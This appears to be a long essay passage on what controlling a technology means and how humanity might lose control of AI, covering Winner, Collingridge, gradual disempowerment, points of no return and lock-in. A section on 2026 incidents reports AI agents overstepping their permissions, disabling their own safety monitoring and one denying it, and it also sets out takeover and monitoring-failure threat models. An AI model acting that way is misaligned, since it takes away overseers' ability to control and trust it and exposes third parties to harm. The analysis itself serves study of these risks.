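Winner's reply to the political scientist Charles Lindblom is stronger. Lindblom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole system, because a society can proceed by small steps and each important interest has some agency or group to defend it. Winner pointed out that this method works only while change is slow, as Lindblom himself had said. He asked whether small adjustments stop adding up to a sensible result at some level of complexity or speed of change. He did not say what that level or speed would be, and nobody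 has since found a general way to calculate it.

Winner's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. In 1966 a group of analysts reported to the Pentagon that American bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. American commanders could have stopped the bombing on any day. Their staff carefully counted wrecked bridges, roads and railway lines, but did not systematically connect those counts with the enemy's ability and will to fight. This is an organizational form of Wiener's ataxia, and it supports a weaker form of step 3, that people cannot steer a system if they don't know how it affects the thing they care about.

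The objection is harder to defend for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers can usually specify what each component should do and test whether it does so. Nobody can write such a specification for a large neural network, because training produces the network and its makers cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do with every input. They therefore have to rely much more on testing it and restricting what it can access. Copies of a network also share its faults, so one defect may appear in millions of places at once. Updates arrive within months, whereas aircraft engineers had decades to learn from separate crashes.

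### Owners who choose

Other critics say that the whole discussion obscures who is responsible. Winner quotes the economist Seymour Melman, who wrote about the arms industry that "men may be captives, but only of other men." The computer scientist Jaron Lanier took the same view of AI in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*. He argued that AI is a tool and a form of collaboration among the people whose work it draws on, and that treating it as a creature makes its owners more likely to manage it badly.

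The opposing view, technological determinism, claims that technology develops in an order of its own, whatever people want, and that it determines what kind of society people have. Either claim could be true without the other. The economist Robert Heilbroner supported the first with cases of simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Such cases suggest that some inventions become likely once their ingredients exist, but they don't show that every society must use them in the same way. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while neighbouring Italy closed its last ones in 1990 after a referendum.

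The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went further in 1984, arguing that social groups settle even the design of a machine. Their main example was the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high front wheel of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, but many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists thought they looked ridiculous until riders who used them started winning. The modern low bicycle became standard only when it satisfied several groups at once. Winner objected in 1993 that such studies leave out the people who have no say in the design, as well as the effects of the finished machine on everyone.

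Winner's book contains a case that can support either side. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered the German army to mobilize when a report arrived that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to turn the whole army east against Russia. Moltke said this was impossible. A single corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, there were forty corps, and the timetable had taken a year to write. To the Kaiser, the machinery seemed unstoppable. But the historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner took the story, cites evidence that the army could have changed the plan. If so, it was Moltke who constrained the Kaiser, as Melman would say, and complexity mattered because it left the Kaiser unable to check what Moltke told him.

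Complex organizations also make it hard to tell who made a decision. Winner describes the trial of William Calley, the American lieutenant who led the killing of civilians at My Lai. Calley's lawyers argued that he was too small a part of the army to be responsible, while his superiors said they had been too far away to know. A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not find out where important decisions had been made. People still make decisions in such organizations, and the confusion gives them an excuse. Some of them may create it on purpose.

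The determinist's better reply is that competition can produce results nobody chose. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey, at a reported cost of about $300 million, to save traders a few thousandths of a second. Each trading firm could choose whether to pay for the faster link, but a firm that refused would lose business to those that paid. The result was a market too fast for people to follow, which nobody had chosen. The problem here is that the firms failed to agree, and a rule that binds all of them could solve it.

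### Complexity as a brake

If complexity is so hard to handle, it may stop technology from running away. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists. Each addition tends to bring less benefit than the ones before, until maintaining them takes more resources than they provide. The later Roman emperors paid for a larger army and administration with heavier taxes and with coins that contained less and less silver. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, and in his account many people then found it less of a burden than keeping the existing system going.

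Lanier made a similar argument about computing in 2000. He observed that hardware kept improving exponentially while large programs grew slower, more bloated and more fragile, and concluded that faster chips alone would not produce a runaway intelligence. Vinge had described much the same failure as his alternative to the singularity. AI that writes and checks software may weaken this limit because it makes complicated programs easier to manage, but it may also lead people to write far more of them.

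Tainter's argument counts against endless acceleration, but it doesn't show that societies can control their systems, because a society that stalls or collapses under the burden of those systems has hardly controlled them.

### Early ignorance, late weakness

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge restated the problem as a dilemma that is now named after him. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This version doesn't rely on the claim that technology has a will or that systems are too complex to grasp. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission that studied motor cars in the first decade of the 20th century and thought the worst problem was the dust they raised from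 untarred roads.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and people sometimes do foresee a technology's harms early or control it after it has become widespread. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 doctors were publicly warning that it would poison people, but they lacked the power to stop it. Decades later, when nearly every car ran on it, governments got rid of it. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021, after about a century of harm.

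Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to foresee a technology's effects well enough to regulate it early. He recommended working on the other half of the dilemma by preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to correct, and by keeping alternatives available so that nobody depends on a single system. But a company that keeps an alternative running has to pay for two systems while its competitors pay for one.

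## What it means to control a technology, and to lose control

Pilots lost control of the Boeing 737 MAX, while regulators kept it. Anyone who claims that people have "lost control" of a technology therefore has to specify which people and what they were trying to achieve.

### The parts of control

Control requires a controller, a goal, information about what the system is doing, a means of correcting it, and enough time to do so. Losing any one of these means losing control, but each loss calls for a different repair. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates many such failures with a truck driver, and the table adapts its examples.

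| Missing part | Result | On the road | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nobody is steering. | The driver has a heart attack. | Someone who can take over |
| Goal | The controller steers well towards the wrong thing. | The driver sticks to the planned route after a road closure. | A review of the plan |
| Information | The controller cannot tell what is happening. | Low sun blinds the driver. | Better sensors |
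| Means of correction | The controller knows what to do but cannot do it. | The brakes fail. | A second set of brakes |
| Time | The right action comes too late. | The driver brakes a moment after seeing the obstacle. | A lower speed |

As Wiener's comparison with ataxia implied, a second set of brakes does nothing for a driver who cannot see the road.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes two ways a correction can fail. The command may never reach the system, as when a brake line breaks, or it may arrive but the system does not respond as expected, as when working brakes lock the wheels on ice.

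A controller also needs enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated this precisely in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. Then even the best controller cannot reduce the number of different results below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four results remain possible, so the controller cannot guarantee a single one. Many disturbances at once can have a similar effect. An air defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail when a thousand arrive together.

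### Three definitions

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and to attain them reliably. By this definition nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable.

The definition is about what people achieve, whether or not they command anything, so they can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated false evidence than it can check becomes less able to reach correct verdicts, even if every AI model involved did exactly what its user asked.

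Chin and colleagues apply this at three scales. For individuals, they cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. These people solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent among people who had never had the assistant. For organizations, the example is the payments company Klarna, which reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. For humanity as a whole, the danger is that many institutions come to share the same faults. In late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses bought for their own software.

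People lose control all the time in this sense, and Chin and colleagues even count missed trains. This is useful because it shows that an AI need not be superintelligent to cause a loss of control. But it also means that we learn very little from the claim that "AI is causing a loss of control" unless the speaker specifies who is losing control and over which goal. Changing goals create a further difficulty, because someone who gave up every goal that a machine obstructed would still attain the remaining ones, and so might count as fully in control. Chin and colleagues treat replacing good goals with worse ones as a failure in its own right, but then somebody has to judge which goals are worse.

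Safety engineers define control more narrowly as keeping a system within stated safety limits. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI with a method that other safety-critical industries have used for decades. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part, and then asks how each control action could go wrong. This can reveal accidents in which no component breaks. For example, an AI system may work exactly as it was trained to and still contribute to a disaster through its interactions with the people and machines around it.

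Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers one simple arrangement of controller and controlled system. It does not fully address groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or systems with no single controller, and they call its application to superintelligence an open question. These are the cases that matter most in arguments about the singularity.

The narrowest of the three definitions comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. It limits the term to cases where general-purpose AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between those last two possibilities, since emergency planning can restore control only in the first.

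### Lost by whom, and how

A stolen truck is out of its owner's control, but the thief can still steer it. Similarly, when a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download, it can no longer shut down every copy, but whoever runs a copy can still switch that one off. The European Union's code of practice for AI models, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not specify which humans, so it is unclear whether such a release already counts as a loss of control.

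The word "anyone" in the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control settles that question, but it also excludes cases in which nearly everyone has lost control. If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule everybody else, the definition would not apply because the group would still have control.

The report calls loss of control *active* when AI systems undermine human control and *passive* when people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. Its chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition and adds that people might deliberately release AI systems that act on their own.

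People can surrender control to AI systems, or AI systems can seize it, and either can happen quickly or slowly. A frightened government could hand its air defences to an AI system overnight, and an AI system with hidden aims could spend years gaining access to one thing after another. Speed determines how long people have to react, and when an AI system seizes control, it is also working against them. Better monitoring is a good defence against a hidden takeover, but it does much less to prevent a handover that everyone can see and most people like.

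### Hard cases

An autopilot has information, a means of correction and very fast reactions, but it holds a course that the crew selected. The crew remains in control as long as it can notice a problem and take over. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and controls still worked, but the pilots kept the nose too high, did not recognize that the aircraft had stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later. All 228 people on board died. The pilots lost control without anyone taking it from them. When the autopilot disconnected, they had to fly an aircraft whose behavior they did not understand, and people who have long relied on a machine may be poorly prepared to take over in that situation.

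A central bank has almost complete control over its own interest rate, loose control over inflation, and none over the price of a particular loaf of bread. It works with figures that are weeks old, and its decisions can take more than a year to have their full effect. When American inflation reached 9 percent in June 2022, the Federal Reserve had badly missed its 2 percent target, but it still had the means to bring inflation down. A year later inflation was about 3 percent, partly because of higher interest rates and partly because shortages had eased. Whether the bank was in control in 2022 depends on the period considered. Britain divides control between the government, which sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England, which pursues it.

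Markets have information, in the form of prices, and correction, because firms that misjudge demand lose money, but they have no controller and no goal. Calling a market "out of control" can therefore only mean that some party, such as a government, isn't getting the result it wants. The lack of a controller is not a disaster in itself, since large cities get bread every morning without anyone being in charge of the supply.

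Parents permanently lose control of a child who grows up and can resist them, and most regard this as success. If the child were a machine, this would fit the International AI Safety Report's description of lost control, since the child is outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A warning about lost control therefore needs a further premise about what the system will do afterwards. The comparison with parents is limited, though, because people have always raised children, and a child who turns out badly is about as strong as everyone else, so other people can enforce the law against them.

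### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people might hand over control without deciding to. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that plots to take power.

It starts from the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people to function. If machines do the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because a strike by workers nobody needs has no force.

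In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. The economy produces what ordinary people want largely because they have money, and most of them have money because they work. If AI took over the work, that income would go to whoever owned or directed the AI, and production would shift toward what they wanted. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide.

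States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to make their governments more responsive. A state that taxed AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

The argument about culture is similar but less familiar. Ideas have always depended on human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an idea in circulation even if it harmed people.

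Each of these systems can also undermine the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence laws and public opinion, so people may not be able to rely on the state to protect their wages.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer have much influence over the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

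### Objections and replies

New technology has usually made people better off, and earlier predictions of permanent unemployment were wrong. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all of them. Their reply works only if machines can do every job as well and as cheaply as people. In their simplified model, wages rise for a time, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a decade of rising wages would not refute their argument, so it would be hard to test in time for the result to matter.

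Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Historically, people have organized against technologies they disliked, and their efforts have led to laws, bans and reversals. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of superhuman AI to cause major social upheaval, possibly before such AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

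Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people may fail to coordinate because pressures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of control seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Much would depend on timing, because workers have far more bargaining power before an employer replaces them than afterwards.

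A more basic doubt is whether institutions serve people because they need them. Slave owners needed the labour of slaves but did not serve their interests, since being needed helps only people who can withhold what is needed. Conversely, pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that working people keep those democracies running and expect to grow old themselves.

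Oil states are a partial test of the argument, because much of their revenue does not depend on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates collect no personal income tax and, as the argument would predict, give citizens little say in national government, though they also spend generously on their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can evidently survive some weakening of the state's dependence on its citizens, even though that dependence helped to create them. But Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't tell from Norway what would happen if the state needed none of that.

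### Whether humanity ever had control

Some critics say humanity cannot lose control of its future because it never had any. Humanity has no government and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say humanity's goals emerge from interactions among billions of people and many institutions.

Even so, it has sometimes behaved like a controller. By the mid-1980s scientists had strong evidence that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these chemicals and later phased them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. With climate change, the same governments have had good information for decades but agreed on much weaker corrections.

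Chin and colleagues discuss a more radical view, held by the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, not command it, and that people should aim for "attunement" instead of control. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who watches how a system behaves and adjusts its conditions until it reliably produces the desired result is in control of it, whatever the method is called. This seems right, although much political action would not count as control by this standard because its results are not reliable.

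"Humanity loses control" can plausibly mean that people lose their ability to correct one another's mistakes. Until now, people have made nearly all important decisions, and when one group decided badly, others could often resist it, compete with it or eventually replace it. No one holds all of this ability, but people could still lose it. If the phrase instead means that a single controller loses power, the claim is false because there was never such a controller.

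### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases from that year in which AI agents did things nobody had authorized, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included questions about whether the action was acceptable before it went ahead. The payment took place on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. In the hospital case, another AI model that was grading the work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

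OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access for models in training and testing and by monitoring more of their activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Sometimes outsiders told the public before the developer did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

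In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted and published an investigation in October.

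Most of these cases were failures of information. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for months it did not know there was anything to stop. This makes another case more worrying than its direct effects suggest. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

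OpenAI lost control in these cases by Chin and colleagues' definition, because it wanted its agents to stay within their permissions and they did not. Barrett and colleagues would probably agree in the cases where an agent crossed a safety limit. None of the cases counts as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could still stop the agents and change their behavior without prohibitive effort or expense.

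The report lists three conditions for a lasting loss of control of the active kind. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, which includes hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and continuing to operate when people try to stop them. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so. Everyone else who could intervene, including the owners of the computers and the governments that can order a shutdown, would also have to fail to stop them.

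In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough. That is less reassuring now that agents handle much longer tasks. Information about misbehaviour may also become harder to get. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Fortune also quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of a group that monitors AI companies, as saying that American transparency laws so far would not cover incidents like these. If he is right, outsiders would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

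Passive loss of control would occur, without any AI system resisting, if hospitals, banks and governments depended on AI agents so heavily that switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on.

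## When a change can no longer be undone

Dependence on AI agents can be temporary. Hospitals and banks that could not switch off their agents this year might build a substitute and switch them off in five years. A "point of no return" means something permanent, a moment after which a specified actor with specified means can never again restore an acceptable state.

A claim that a change can no longer be undone is incomplete unless it specifies who could act, by what means, to avoid what outcome, and when. For example, a doctor with a rabies vaccine can save almost anyone who comes in soon after a bite from a rabid dog, but once symptoms appear, usually one to three months later, almost every patient dies. For a doctor today, the point of no return is therefore at about the onset of symptoms. Before Louis Pasteur first gave his vaccine to a bitten child in 1885, doctors had no such treatment,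 and the point of no return came weeks earlier, at infection.

### A harm that doubles every year

Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. Society can reverse at most 100 units, and its response takes effect three years after the decision to act. The harm reaches 100 units after about 6.6 years (log₂ 100), so society has to decide by about year 3.6, when the harm is 12.5 units, an eighth of what it can reverse.

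In general, if a harm starts at H₀ and doubles every T years, society can reverse at most K, and the response takes d years, then

last useful moment = T × log₂(K/H₀) − d

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Harm passes the limit | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Society can reverse 200 units | 7.6 years | 4.6 years |
| The response takes 1 year | 6.6 years | 5.6 years |
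| The harm doubles every 2 years | 13.3 years | 10.3 years |

Doubling society's capacity gives it only one more year, because the harm reaches the new limit after one more doubling. Cutting the delay from three years to one gains two years, as much as quadrupling capacity would. Slowing the harm's growth helps most. If the harm instead doubled every five months, it would pass the limit in less than three years, so with a three-year delay, a response would have to begin before the harm did.

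People also have to notice the harm. If they notice it at 10 units, they have about four months left to decide. If they notice it at 20 units, they are eight months too late, even though they could easily reverse that much harm if they could act at once.

The model is crude, because real responses start to work gradually and a growing harm may damage the capacity to reverse it. But delay has a similar effect in more realistic models. *Mitigation of tipping point transitions by time-delay feedback control* (2019) simulates a system with a good and a bad resting state, and random shocks that can knock it from one to the other. Corrections kept the system near the good state even when they were based on information 2 units of the model's time old, but failed when the delay exceeded 5.

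Inertia in the system itself can have the opposite effect, delaying the point of no return. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) describes a system whose resting states disappear as conditions change, but which takes a while to move away from where it was resting. The point of no return always comes after the resting states disappear. Someone who could restore the old conditions quickly might therefore cross the threshold and still get back. Whether the last chance to reverse the change comes before or after the threshold depends on whether the system or the response is slower.

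### Several dates for the same climate

Climate scientists have calculated a point of no return from explicit assumptions. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy rises by two percentage points a year once they start.

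Governments that could raise the share by five points a year would have until 2045 to start. If they could also remove a lot of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century, the slower programme could start as late as 2042. But if they wanted a 95 percent chance of success instead of 67 percent, they would have had to start by 2022. Two people who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether the world has passed the point of no return because one of them tolerates more risk.

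The phrase also sounds more final than the calculation supports. After 2035, under the main assumptions, governments would have missed one target at one level of risk. They could still limit warming to 2.2 degrees instead of 3, which would matter a great deal.

### Regions with no way back

The general theory behind such calculations comes from viability theory, a branch of the mathematics of control. The state of a system, x, changes according to

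dx/dt = f(x, u)

where u is the action that a controller picks at each moment from a set U of possible actions. Some states are acceptable and the rest are not. The *viability kernel* contains the acceptable states from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable forever. The *capture basin* of a target contains all the states from which some course of action reaches the target in a finite time.

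Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues developed a closely related scheme for the Earth and its societies in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (2016). They picture humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunlit (acceptable) and dark (unacceptable) stretches. The current carries the boat, and the crew can row against it except where it is too strong. The scheme sorts every position on the river by what the crew can still achieve by rowing.

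| Region | The best the crew can still do |
|---|---|
| Upstream | Reach a place where the boat stays in the sun without rowing |
| Downstream | Reach a place where the boat can stay in the sun, but only if the crew keeps rowing |
| Eddies | Come back to the sun again and again, but never stay |
| Abysses | Spend some time in the sun at most, before ending up in the dark for good |
| Trenches | Nothing: the boat never reaches the sun again |

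The boat can move down this list but never up, so each border is a different point of no return. Crossing the highest one is not obviously a disaster. Heitzig and colleagues suggest a downstream "machine world" in which people have changed the ecosystem irreversibly but control nature in minute detail. People there would not have lost control, although they could never stop managing nature, and life might be good for as long as they kept it up.

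*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restated the scheme in terms of viability theory. A trench is then any state from which the available actions cannot bring the system into the acceptable region, or in the theory's terms, any state outside that region's capture basin. This makes the dependence on the actor and the means exact, because the set of available actions, U, accounts for both. Adding an action to U can shrink the trenches, as Pasteur's vaccine did, but can never enlarge them.

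Whether a change can still be undone depends on delay and inertia as well as the system's current position. A boat just above a waterfall may be safe if it is drifting slowly, but a faster boat in the same spot will go over.

The scheme defines its terms but does not predict when a change will become irreversible. Heitzig and colleagues chose their examples for simplicity, and the model that Kittel and colleagues analysed has only three variables: carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Nobody has an equation for a whole civilization, and humanity is made up of many groups with different aims.

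### Too late before anything has happened

People may lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover while their lives are still comfortable. In 2020 the forecaster Kokotajlo wrote that this point of no return can come years before any takeover, and he described three ways it could happen. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and competitors who cannot be persuaded of the danger are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown, while safety research falls behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but AI persuasion has made public debate so tribal that governments no longer take the risk seriously.

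These scenarios differ in how firmly they rule out undoing the change. Only the first involves a superhuman machine. In the other two, the obstacle is other people, who might change their minds after a bad enough accident. Kokotajlo would need to show that no such accident would happen in time or that it would make no difference.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point a few months earlier in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord puts the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century at one in six. He dates a catastrophe to the moment that potential is lost, even if people die much later, and said "we should focus on the time of action". With an asteroid, that would be the last day a deflection mission could still succeed, or the last day people could start storing enough food.

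The last day for deflecting an asteroid and the last day for storing food are different because they depend on different means. Ord also mentioned that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. With today's rockets, then, such an asteroid could not be deflected however early astronomers saw it coming, but there could still be a last day for storing food.

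One reader objected that Kokotajlo had made a point of no return sound like a fact about the world, when it depends on what the people in question can do. A ball dropped from a great height, ignoring air resistance, gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on the net available. If the net can stop a ball moving at up to 49 metres per second, the point of no return comes after five seconds. If it can stop one moving at twice that speed, the point comes after ten.

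The reader also doubted that any single date exists, because influence usually fades gradually. Suppose a group has a 40 percent chance of preventing a disaster if it acts now, and the chance halves every two years. It reaches 10 percent after four years and falls below 1 percent after nearly eleven. Kokotajlo's definition refers to losing the ability to reduce risk "significantly", which could put the date at either of these points or anywhere in between.

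Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss in a closing paragraph, where he wrote that it might take several years and might already have begun. His practical advice, to avoid career plans that take a long time to produce results, mostly still holds. Even though a smooth decline has no deadline, there is reason to hurry, because the group in the example loses as much influence in the first two years as in all the years that follow.

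*My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026 by the blogger Scott Alexander, defines the point of no return as the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to eliminate humans at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Alexander's estimates, which he calls "hand-wavey", are a 25 percent chance that this point comes within three years of AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, a 50 percent chance within ten years, and a 75 percent chance within fifty.

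Given the companies' current safety efforts, Alexander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first AI systems past this point would want to eliminate humanity. So in his view people will probably pass it and survive, but they would have lost a safeguard, and their future would depend on what the AI systems wanted.

### Able to turn back but unwilling

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a forum discussion of a later essay, distinguishes two points of no return. The "hard" point comes when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. The "soft" point comes when people could still switch them off but won't, because the economy, armies or personal relationships depend on them too much. The essay's author expects the soft point to come first and thinks it is about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

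A second definition in the essay puts the soft point at the moment when too little "geopolitical will" is left for a shutdown. A commenter objected that political will can come back after it is lost, in which case there has been no point of no return. For example, a Chinese leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and demand negotiations, or voters who had lost their jobs might elect a government hostile to AI. The author replied that he meant a state so thoroughly captured that no independent will to govern was left.

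The reply saves the claim by making it much stronger. The author would have to show not just that reversing the change is unpopular today, but that nobody with the power to reverse it could ever want to again. In one small precedent, users' attachment to a model delayed its removal by six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, and removed it again in February 2026. But one chatbot with a ready replacement is far easier to give up than a system that runs a country's hospitals.

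In viability theory, the dispute is about whether U, the set of available actions, should include actions that people are able to take but never would. An engineer should normally include them, but a forecaster can leave them out because they have no chance of happening.

### Extinction and lock-in

Extinction is the clearest cause of irreversibility, because no living members are left to rebuild the species from. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condor, and the 27 birds then in captivity were the only ones alive. The species recovered from those birds, and more than 500 condors live today. The last Pyrenean ibex died in 2000, leaving no captive population to breed from, and a clone born in 2003 from her frozen cells lived for only a few minutes. Future techniques may let people reverse even an extinction like this one. Human extinction is different because no human would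 be left to reverse it, whatever techniques existed.

*Lock-in* is a state of society that sustains itself and resists change for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, and he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it.

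*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that a dominant institution could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper argues that this would be feasible but says little about how likely it is.

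The argument is that an institution could store its values without loss, either as digital records or as whole artificial minds that it could consult about new situations. It could give its work to AI systems that shared those values, and check them against fresh copies of the originals to keep their values from drifting. If it already had more economic and military power than everyone else combined, it could also watch for rivals and suppress them.

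The argument's strongest step concerns storage. If each copy of a record has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. Voting does not protect against faults that all the copies share, such as a mistake in the original values.

The argument is weakest on drift, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of it. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failing in any one year below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has experience of an institution that reliable.

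They also give a general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent within a thousand years and over 99 percent within five thousand. But this argument holds only if the state is permanent. If a locked-in society has the same 0.1 percent chance each year of breaking out, it will probably break out within a thousand years.

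Past attempts to make power permanent have mostly failed quickly. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years, chose a king to succeed him and said he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up". He died in November 1975. With the king's cooperation, Spain held free elections in June 1977 and adopted a democratic constitution the following year.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would answer that AGI removes the causes of such failures, because an AI ruler would not die and machines that replaced soldiers and officials would not change sides. But they also cite an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, which suggests that death is a smaller factor than it seems. No longer needing human supporters would matter more, since a ruler who doesn't rely on human soldiers has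 little to fear from a mutiny. This independence from human support also makes gradual disempowerment hard to reverse.

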